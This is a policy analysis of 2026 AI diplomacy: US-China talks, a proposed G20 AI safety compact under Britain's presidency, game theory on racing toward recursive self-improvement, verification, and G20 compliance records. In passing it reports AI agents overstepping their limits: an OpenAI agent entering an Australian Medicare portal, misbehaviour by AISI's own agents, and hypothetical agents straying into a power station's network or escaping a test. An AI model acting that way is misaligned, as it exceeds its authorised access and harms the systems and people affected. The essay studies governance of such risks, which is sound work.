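China wants a larger role for international institutions than the United States does. In 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that emphasised equal rights for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wants to base in Shanghai. At a conference there a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly poorer countries, according to Asia Times (2026). In mid-November the foreign ministry again called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

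The United States wants no new bodies, while China is promoting one, the Shanghai organisation. Washington would probably block any mention of it in the compact, and Beijing would have the same reason to refuse a text that gave the leading role to the American centre. The easiest solution is for the compact to set tasks and let each government choose who carries them out.

Judging by this record, China could fairly easily accept the wording of the first guardrail and the scientific half of the fourth. The second is harder, since Chinese companies report to their own government and publishing accidents would embarrass both the companies and the government. Independent checks would be the hardest to accept. Beijing might let experts examine Chinese laboratories if the experts were Chinese, but the American government would then doubt their independence.

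### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on chips. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used the meetings mainly to gather information. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi agreed on a one-sentence principle that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

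Trump reopened the subject when he visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to The Wire China, American media reported three planned topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had at first issued no similar statement. Bessent did promise a protocol on best practices to keep models from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

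In mid-September Bessent said that Washington was open to discussing shared AI risks with China (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). On 20 September he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xinhua called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

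Xi then travelled to Washington, where the two presidents agreed to the dialogue and a communication channel. The next round was due in November, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China calls the talks the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and says the leaders chose that term. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was not superintelligent on any usual definition, so an American official might conclude that the dialogue did not cover a similar intrusion in China.

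By 17 November neither government had announced a date for the November round or said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a serious incident, or what either side should do after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the plan with the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent strayed from a test into the network of a Chinese power station, American officials might think the event too small to report, and Chinese officials might take the silence as proof that it was deliberate.

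In other forums, the United States treats China as a source of risk. The same month, EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the United States and eight other governments would work together to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China.

### Why rivals might hold back together

Governments that compete this hard might still accept a common limit if each feared the technology more than losing to the other. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) examines when that would happen, using a game in which each of two players decides whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). The players could be companies or countries, and here they are the United States and China.

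A player that starts RSI gains 1 but causes expected damage of r to each player. In the first version of the game the risks add up, so if both start, each ends with 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. The table gives the American results in the four cases that Conitzer works through. China's results are the same with the roles reversed.

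| Risk from RSI | Both start | Only the US starts | Only China starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, risks add up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| r = 3/4, risks add up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, risks do not add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

With a risk of 1/4, each country does better by starting, whatever the other does. Both are also better off if both start than if neither does, so neither has any reason to want a limit.

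With a risk of 3/4, each country still does better by starting, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 0.25 by starting and 0 by holding back. If China starts, the United States gets −0.5 by starting and −0.75 by holding back. But if both start, each gets −0.5, when both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever the risk is between 1/2 and 1. Each country has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because either would gain by breaking it.

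At a risk of 3/2, even a purely selfish country loses more than it gains by starting its own project. No agreement is necessary, provided that both governments know how large the risk is.

Conitzer then drops the assumption that the risks add up. RSI might instead be either safe or disastrous no matter who starts it, so a second project would add no danger. If China has already started, the United States faces the full risk anyway and might as well take the benefit, which improves its result from −1.5 to −0.5. If China holds back, the United States prefers to hold back too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, in which both players want to cooperate, but only if each trusts the other to do so. This scenario matches a common argument for pressing ahead, that the other side will do so regardless.

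Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who like burning candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would give up candles if living there alone, but neither gains by doing so while the other keeps lighting them. He thinks the tenants could end up in this absurd position if they had always burned tiny candles safely and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. AI companies have likewise grown used to pushing ahead with less dangerous methods. He concludes that people should be able to coordinate on the safer course, and that nobody yet understands the risks of RSI well enough to call it safe.

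Conitzer believes the risks from two projects partly add up. If a second project adds half as much risk as the first, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma for risks from 2/3 to 1 and a Stag Hunt for risks from 1 to 2. The distinction matters for Manchester because a voluntary declaration could work in a Stag Hunt by reassuring two governments that would both rather wait, but it cannot remove the temptation to cheat in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

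Rivalry makes trust more important. Conitzer sets the value of the other side's RSI at zero, but a government may also fear being left behind. Suppose that a country loses a further 1 if only its rival starts. With risks that add up and r = 3/2, if China starts, the United States gets −2.5 by holding back and −2 by starting too. Holding back, which was the right choice whatever China did, is now right only if China also holds back.

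The model leaves out a lot. It treats the two countries as equals, though American companies are ahead. It also assumes that both agree on r, but experts do not. At an October meeting organised by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which RSI would be acceptable. Suggestions ranged from repairing weak computer systems to ensuring that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. A White House that expects somewhat better software and a British prime minister who expects a loss of control would in effect be playing different games.

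Companies hand over research to AI a little at a time, and people get used to each step, so there is no single moment when anyone decides to do it. Conitzer notes that people could create a clear decision point by defining a red line. A G20 standard would be useful for this even without penalties, because the two governments need to define the line before they can agree to stop at it.

### Checking that the other side complies

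A red line helps only if each government can find out whether the other has crossed it, and unverified promises have a poor record. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it, joined it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Nuclear arms control worked better because inspectors could count things. Under the American–Soviet missile treaty of 1987, each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. They checked what came out without needing to see how the factory worked. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing hardware. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power supply, and an inspector could count the chips inside.

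The same chips can run a customer service bot in the morning and a research programme in the afternoon, so an inspector would have to know what the software was doing. Companies guard that information most closely. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not say precisely how much the company's research had sped up. Chinese inspectors in California and American inspectors in Hangzhou would get far less help than METR did.

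Even counting the chips could fail. In November, EconoTimes relayed a report that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips had reached Chinese companies through a single network. If American officials cannot track the chips they are trying to keep out of China, they will not trust a Chinese inventory.

Incident reports are easier to check, since a serious incident usually has a victim. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's records and China did not report it, the hospital might still discover the intrusion. The United States would then know that China had either missed the incident or chosen not to report it. Victims can miss break-ins and attackers can disguise them, but this check does not require letting foreigners into a laboratory. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting in a similar way, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical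 information.

### Whether they would agree

The best reason to expect an agreement is that both governments have already accepted much of its content elsewhere. They have agreed to talk about AI's risks and to warn each other of incidents. Neither would gain if a criminal gang used a model to make a virus. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai call the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and see the dialogue on AI as more pragmatic since the May summit. The Manchester text would not be binding either, so neither government would give up much by agreeing to it.

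Sceptics question China's sincerity. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted before the May summit that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommended narrow talks combined with the strongest possible pressure through export controls. The September agreement to create an incident channel is only weak evidence against his prediction until someone uses the channel.

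Chip controls are the most likely cause of failure. China has wanted them loosened since Geneva, and would value that more than anything else in exchange for limits on its laboratories. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any such trade, as it did in 2024, and Bessent kept the subject out of the September talks. Burnham cannot offer American chips, so he would be asking China to accept restraint in return for American restraint that it would have trouble verifying.

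Each side can also suspect that a limit favours the other. Beijing may think a halt would preserve the American lead, while Washington may think the rule would restrict American companies more, since they have probably handed over more of their research to AI. These complaints contradict each other, but each government can sincerely believe its own, and companies in each country will repeat their government's complaint.

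If it accepted the compact, the United States would have to discuss with the whole G20 what it now prefers to discuss with China alone. This would be a small concession if the text created no new body and left each country to write its own rules. China would have to make a much larger one by accepting outside scrutiny of its laboratories without any relief on chips. Britain could reduce the difference by asking both countries for incident reports first and leaving inspections until later. Negotiators would probably also keep a statement that humans should remain in control, as long as it did not specify how to verify this.

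## Britain's claim to be a mediator

The United States and China already discuss AI without Britain's help. A mediator would be useful only if it could get the two governments to agree to something they would not have agreed to on their own.

### What a mediator does

A mediator helps the sides in a dispute reach an agreement but leaves the decision to them, whereas an arbitrator decides for them. Mediation is easy to confuse with convening, setting an agenda or leading a coalition. Suppose the United States and China disagree about how quickly to report a serious AI incident. A convener brings their officials together, and whoever sets the agenda makes sure they discuss the deadline. The leader of a coalition gathers a dozen governments that want a 24-hour deadline and presses the United States and China to accept it. A mediator asks each side in private what it could accept, learns that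 one fears embarrassment and the other fears leaks, and suggests a 72-hour deadline with confidential reports.

The G20 presidency lets Britain convene the meetings and set the agenda. It also involves some mediation, since the chair has to find wording that no member will block. Mediating between the two AI powers is harder. Both must accept Britain as mediator, Britain must have something to offer them, and it cannot depend so heavily on one that the other distrusts it.

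Britain would help most as a trusted mediator if the two countries are in Conitzer's Stag Hunt, because it could carry each side's assurances to the other. It could do much less in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Burnham's description of Britain's role has become more modest and much easier to support. In September he spoke of an "honest broker". On 30 November, according to the official transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he referred to Britain's "convening role in the G20" and said that it had no "monopoly on the wisdom here".

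### Whether both sides would accept Britain

The best evidence for Britain's claim is the first AI safety summit, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He invited China over objections from within his own party, and both China and the United States signed the declaration. But Sunak only convened the meeting, and the two governments did not ask him to settle a dispute. It also took place under a different American president, Joe Biden.

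The Paris AI summit in February 2025 is a less helpful precedent for Britain's claim. China signed the declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain gave its own reasons, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, but Chinese officials could still have concluded that it had followed Washington.

Burnham also has to keep Trump's confidence. Before their first meeting as leaders, on 22 September, he said he would assure the president that Britain planned a measured approach. Stanciuc reported that Trump has acknowledged some of AI's risks but has called warnings that it threatens human existence a "HOAX". Burnham has since spoken of a "dangerous tipping point", so he may find it harder to present himself as neutral in Washington.

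Neither government appears to have publicly asked Britain to mediate. Both will have to deal with Britain as G20 chair anyway, but they can be polite for a year and keep the serious bargaining for their own talks.

### What Britain can offer

Britain's main asset is AISI, which has been testing frontier models for three years. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) made the case for it in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, three days after Burnham took office. They write that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. AISI has also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with advice from a panel that more than 30 governments nominated.

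If American and Chinese officials in the talks could not agree on which incidents were serious enough to report, AISI could draft a severity scale based on cases it had studied, including its own agents' misbehaviour in July. Each side might find a British draft easier to accept than one from its rival.

But AISI is limited in what it can share with Beijing, because much of what it knows comes from American companies that have trusted it with their models. It could show Chinese officials how to design a test, but if it told them what it had found in Anthropic's Mythos, Anthropic would probably never give it another model before release.

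Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise with other governments is likely to be most useful to those without a strong institute of their own. Officials in countries such as Argentina or Indonesia might want help judging a developer's safety claims before deciding how to regulate it. Such help could win Britain goodwill in the G20, but it would do less to influence the United States, which has its own testing centre and most of the leading developers.

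Burnham's contacts with laboratory heads should give him an early idea of what companies would tolerate. The Prime Minister's Office says he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI next. All three companies are American or American-owned, and the statement mentions no call to Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. A mediator would want to hear from the Chinese companies too, and Burnham has time to arrange this.

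Some MPs already think the government is too close to Anthropic. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called his plan to stay on at ARIA "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA has no obvious part in the G20 talks, but a Chinese negotiator looking for signs of bias could point to the case.

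Britain could make a more original offer by working on verification, because restraint is hard to trust when it can't be checked. In September, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on AI, suggested in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) that countries invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. Britain has done comparable work on nuclear weapons. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists studied how inspectors could confirm that a container held a warhead without learning the warhead's design. An AI inspector would need a similar method to check what a data centre was doing without seeing a company's code. The method would almost certainly not be ready by November 2027, but Britain could start the research and invite the United States and China to take part.

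### Dependence on the United States

A mediator can be close to one side. In 1978 Egypt accepted President Jimmy Carter as mediator at Camp David even though Israel relied on American weapons and money. That reliance was part of his appeal, because it let him put pressure on Israel. China might also see some value in a mediator with influence in Washington, but the United States can put more pressure on Britain than Britain can put on it.

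The order that cut off Fable and Mythos in June showed how little control Britain has over its supply of AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. The committee also found that the government had no framework for technology partnerships. Much of Britain's cloud infrastructure is American. In 2025 the country's competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market. That December, Washington paused a technology deal with Britain because of trade disputes, three months after signing it.

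Britain cannot quickly build its own AI capacity. Cavanaugh and Singer note that some data centre projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. They think young British AI infrastructure companies such as Fractile and OLIX could give Britain something to trade for access to American and Chinese capabilities.

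However, bargaining for its own access could conflict with Britain's role as a mediator. Suppose Trump offered Britain guaranteed access to the next Mythos if Burnham dropped a clause that China wanted. Burnham would have British hospitals and banks to think about, and China would have good reason to expect him to accept.

The security alliance creates a similar problem. In January 2020 Britain decided to allow the Chinese company Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. Six months later, after the United States restricted Huawei's supply of chips, Britain ordered the removal of all the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, about a month after the Manchester summit.

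Britain also shares intelligence with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes an October agreement with Canada that uses Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting on AI security. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test, the Chinese government would be unlikely to tell Britain in confidence, because it would expect the United States to have the report within days. This makes Britain a poor choice to run an alert channel, though it could still help to write the rules for one.

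### The dispute over a British AI law

Burnham is asking other governments to support guardrails that British law does not yet impose on developers. Two parliamentary committees published separate reports on this in the autumn.

The call for an AI bill in September came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry with ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The report recommended a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions for organisations whose AI damages human rights. It made 20 recommendations in all, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The committee wanted the regulator to cover the whole supply chain (Woollacott,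 *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in particular to developers passing their legal liability on to customers. A council that buys a faulty system for screening benefit claims may be held liable for it, although only the developer knows how it works. The committee's other examples include sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. Fairly ordinary AI is already causing these harms, so the Manchester Compact would not address most of them even if the G20 accepted Burnham's guardrails in full.

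Byrne cites *Guardrails for growth*, a report much closer to Burnham's subject that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that the four principles echoed many of its own. Besides the missing duty to report incidents, the ten gaps the committee identified include the lack of a statutory right to examine models, the lack of power to halt their deployment, and weak protection for whistleblowers. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee on 13 October about the safety concerns that led them to leave, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

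The government's position has shifted, but it has stopped short of a bill. In April the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Carolina Principles favour much the same sector-by-sector approach. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government again stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter.

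When MPs asked about a bill on 30 November, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. He told Byrne that shared guardrails would mean "we are all talking the same language". He added that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill lets ministers add requirements later, but accepted that it does not fully deal with AI. There is a reasonable practical case for agreeing principles first. If Britain legislated in the spring and the G20 then defined an incident differently in November, either companies would have to follow two definitions or Parliament would have to amend a new law.

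Critics reply that Britain can regulate AI at home while it negotiates an international standard. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists an international convention as one of five approaches, alongside targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, and criminal penalties for misuse. It warns that each has limitations if pursued alone. If the Manchester summit produces only vague principles, Britain will have waited a year and AISI will still have no right to demand access to a model. Burnham weakened his own argument when he acknowledged, as Business Quarter reported, that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

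Britain's lack of an AI law gives it some advantages as a mediator. Washington dislikes new AI regulators, and other governments could suspect the European Union of trying to export its AI Act, whereas Britain has no statute to promote. But without a law, AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, which they could withdraw during the negotiations. A short act giving AISI the right to test frontier models before their sale in Britain would fix this without settling everything in the human rights report. Some companies might respond by delaying their British launches, as several have done in the European Union.

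Burnham's new cabinet committee will probably have to make this choice. Its decisions carry the authority of the full cabinet and Burnham chairs it, so it should be able to settle disputes between departments. The Prime Minister's Office says the committee's purpose is "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". These aims will sometimes conflict. For example, if an American company were about to build a large data centre in north-east England, ministers would have to decide whether to risk the investment by giving AISI a legal right to inspect the company's models.

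### The joint call that Britain did not sign

The day before Burnham's UN speech, a group of leaders published a demand for tighter control of the same models. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, organised it. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It makes three demands:

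- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

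The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

News reports also described a call by 22 countries, but this is the same text with the countries miscounted. *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on a Russian technology site, used that number, but the demands it listed match those in the Finnish document, and it named the Australian prime minister as a signatory. The document has 22 signatures but covers 20 countries, because two signatures are Finnish and one is von der Leyen's. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Tekoälyn nopea kehitys vaatii kansainvälistä yhteistyötä* (2026) also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control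 call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission, so one more country may have joined, or this count may also be wrong.

Britain was not among the signatories on 22 September. Stanciuc also listed the United States, China, France, Japan and India as absent. The call remained open to other leaders, but there is no sign that Burnham has added his name. When the Cabinet Office announced the partnership with Canada on 13 October, it praised Canada's prime minister for signing, but the only British contribution it cited was Burnham's UN speech.

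The British government does not appear to have given its reasons for not signing the call, so any explanation is a guess. Burnham's four guardrails overlap with most of the call, so he can hardly object to its general aim. The most likely obstacle to signing is the proposed international institution, which Washington would oppose. Burnham was also about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister, and signing the day before would have been an awkward start.

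Staying out of the call probably helps Britain as a mediator. If Burnham had signed it, American officials could have treated every British draft as a step towards the new institution. The call's supporters can make their own case in the G20, because five of the countries that signed (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) are members, as is the European Union.

Britain alone cannot make a large American or Chinese company change its plans, and a mediator with no alternative to offer depends on both sides wanting a deal. Joining a group that included Germany, Canada and Australia would have given Britain more leverage, because the members could agree to buy AI only from developers that accepted independent testing. The 1987 proposal on bank capital by American and British regulators worked in roughly this way, by making the alternative to a wider agreement less attractive.

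Britain can get some of this strength without signing. Its partnership with Canada includes work on interoperable AI security standards, which would let each country recognise the other's practices. Britain could make similar arrangements with Australia and the European Union during 2027 and offer the results to the G20 as a draft. It would have to do this openly, since Chinese officials would be suspicious of a text that America's allies had settled among themselves.

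### Which role suits Britain

Two assessments from Chatham House, a research institute in London, suggest different roles for Britain. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it, which would mean building a coalition. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) says that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against the loss of control, but that it "needs the US and China on board". Britain could attempt both, but each step that strengthens the coalition will make Britain look less neutral to the US and China, which are outside it.

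Cavanaugh and Singer are optimistic about Britain's tools, but they say it is unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain will have access to the most powerful AI. They expected its success to depend largely on Burnham's choices in his first few months. He has used those months mainly to announce a summit agenda and a set of principles, and has left the question of legal powers open. Cavanaugh and Singer were writing about Britain's own AI policy, before the UN speech, so their praise for AISI is good evidence of British expertise but little help in judging whether Beijing would trust it.

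Britain is probably better placed to mediate between the United States and the governments that signed the September call. It is close to both, shares most of the signatories' aims, and has not committed itself to their new body. It could ask the signatories to give up that body for now, and ask the United States in return to accept a shared definition of a serious incident and a deadline for reporting one. China would still have to agree, but the text would already have wide support, and China would not have to trust Britain with its secrets.

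## Whether a voluntary agreement would be kept and come in time

Even a widely supported text would only be a start, because governments would still have to act on it. Agreement means that governments accept the same text, compliance means that they do what they promised, and effect means that the promise changed what they did. Suppose the G20's members each promise in Manchester to have a national institute that tests frontier models. Britain would comply the same day because it already has AISI, so the promise would have no effect there. If Indonesia set up an institute in 2028 because its president had signed the compact, the promise would have had an effect.

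The G20 has already kept a promise on AI that probably changed nothing. At the New Delhi summit in September 2023, leaders promised to promote cooperation on AI and "further discussions on international governance". *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave full marks to all 20 members it assessed. Under its rules, a government could earn credit with a verbal affirmation or by supporting something it had already started. Argentina's entries include a seminar on web accessibility and AI held ten days after the summit ended, which the organisers had presumably planned before the leaders met.

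### The G20's earlier texts on AI

The G20's main text on AI is still its 2019 principles. The OECD adopted a recommendation on AI in May of that year, and the G20's trade and digital ministers drew their principles from it in June. Borrowing the text saved months of drafting and brought in China, India and Russia, which do not belong to the OECD. One part of the principles describes how those who develop and use AI should behave, and another lists what governments should do, such as paying for research and training workers.

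The principles also include respect for "democratic values" throughout the life of an AI system. China accepted this wording, and four years later its government required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The G20 has no procedure for pointing out the contradiction.

The Johannesburg declaration of November 2025 went further on AI than earlier G20 texts, but mostly on development. According to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, the leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles and welcomed the work of a task force on AI and data. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* explains that they also wanted AI to be "development-oriented", with help for countries with little digital infrastructure. The United States boycotted the summit, and Argentina's foreign minister said his country could not endorse the text. The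 declaration's opening words, "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", do not specify which members agreed to it (G20, 2025).

Before the 2025 Johannesburg summit, Alden and Chan (2025) asked for concrete next steps and detailed action plans in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*. They warned of a "hollowness risk", in which new international bodies on AI exist but lack the resources to change anything. The leaders did little to reduce that risk. In *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, Kirton (2025) counted 195 commitments on all subjects and judged most of them weak, because members largely promised to continue what they were already doing. Very few commitments included a duty to monitor or report on progress.

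At the Johannesburg summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI that would include human oversight, safety by design, transparency, and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. His proposal overlaps with at least three of the guardrails Burnham announced a year later. Modi's call did not lead to a G20 safety compact. The United States took over the G20 presidency about a week after the summit, and the AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026), which ministers issued in September, begin with productivity, industry and jobs.

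The G20's interest in AI has therefore moved from development to industry, and will move to safety in 2027. Each presidency can let the previous one's priorities lapse, so a promise made in Manchester would depend partly on South Korea, which has the chair in 2028. South Korea hosted an AI safety summit in 2024 and is a better successor than most. Burnham could make the promise more likely to be kept by involving South Korean officials in drafting it.

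### How well members keep their promises

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, directed by John Kirton, has graded members on their promises since the first leaders' summit. Its analysts choose some promises from each summit and look for public evidence of what members did. They give each member 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The group converts the average, S, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). If every member complied only partially, the score would be 50%. A score of 75% is therefore halfway between partial and full compliance, and doesn't mean members kept three-quarters of their promises.

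*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) reports average compliance of 71% across 447 assessments of G20 promises from 2008 to 2024. Compliance with digital promises was slightly higher, averaging 75% across 19 assessments. Leaders made 3,656 promises in that period, so the assessments cover roughly one in eight. The assessors prefer promises that they can measure and that members can at least partly fulfil within a year, which probably leaves out some of the hardest.

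The Rome summit of 2021 provides a stricter test on AI than New Delhi does. Leaders there promised to advance implementation of the 2019 principles. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) required strong action in five policy areas for full marks, with some of it aimed at small businesses. It did not count mere declarations or participation in talks. Ten members passed, nine complied partially and South Africa failed, for an overall score of 73%.

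China was among the ten because the five areas came from the part of the principles about investment, skills and other government policies. The analysts did not grade the part on human rights and human control. The evidence that the Rome summit changed policy is also weak. Argentina's record begins with innovation grants on 1 November 2021, the day after the summit ended, so its officials must have prepared them earlier.

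Promises with less in them often get higher scores:

| Promise | How precise it was | Score |
|---|---|---|
| End public finance for new coal power abroad by the end of 2021 (Rome) | One action, with a date | 33% |
| Implement the AI principles (Rome) | Five areas of policy, no date | 73% |
| Work with digital platforms on transparency (Rio de Janeiro, 2024) | A general aim, no date | 79% |
| Support inclusive growth (Rome) | A general aim, no date | 95% |
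| Cooperate on AI and discuss how to govern it (New Delhi, 2023) | More talks, no date | 100% |

The coal promise, which applied only to plants that do not capture their emissions, had the lowest score of the 21 promises that Dawe and colleagues assessed. But to keep it, a member had to stop doing something by a set date, while a government could keep a promise to support inclusive growth by carrying on as before.

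Five examples are too few to establish a rule, and Kirton found signs of the opposite in some subjects. Members complied more with specific health promises, and compliance on climate was higher when deadlines were short. So Burnham has no good reason to avoid a deadline for reporting incidents. Kirton also found that compliance was 74% in subjects with a matching international organisation, such as the OECD for tax, compared with an average of 71%. The difference is too small to prove much, but it gives some support for having an existing body do the follow-up, which would also suit the White House.

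The scores can change a good deal with the date of the assessment. The G20 Research Group scored compliance with the promise on digital platforms at 55% in its interim report, which covered the months to May 2025, and at 79% in its final report. Members may have done more after May, or the analysts may have found more evidence.

The American compliance score is the most worrying one for the Manchester Compact. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gave the United States 27% for keeping the promises made in Rio de Janeiro, the lowest score of any member, while China got 77% and Britain 88%. Biden had agreed to those promises in November 2024, two months before Trump took office, so the American score mostly reflects a change of government. Under Trump, the United States still got full marks on energy supply chains and fertiliser. It would probably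 do better on a compact that Trump had signed, at least until his term ends in January 2029.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also made promises about AI at four separate summits outside the G20.

| Summit | What governments mainly agreed | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley**, November 2023 | To identify the risks of frontier AI together | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain |
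| **Seoul**, May 2024 | To work on thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China |
| **Paris**, February 2025 | To make AI inclusive and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
| **New Delhi**, February 2026 | To cooperate voluntarily on spreading AI's benefits | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain |

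The United States and China both signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, neither of which set limits for companies. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios told delegates that the Trump administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign the New Delhi declaration because it was voluntary and included very little governance.

The Bletchley summit still had some effect. The governments there backed a shared scientific report on the risks, which became the International AI Safety Report, and the United States announced its own testing institute during the summit. These results came much more from specific tasks that were funded and staffed than from the declaration's general language on risk.

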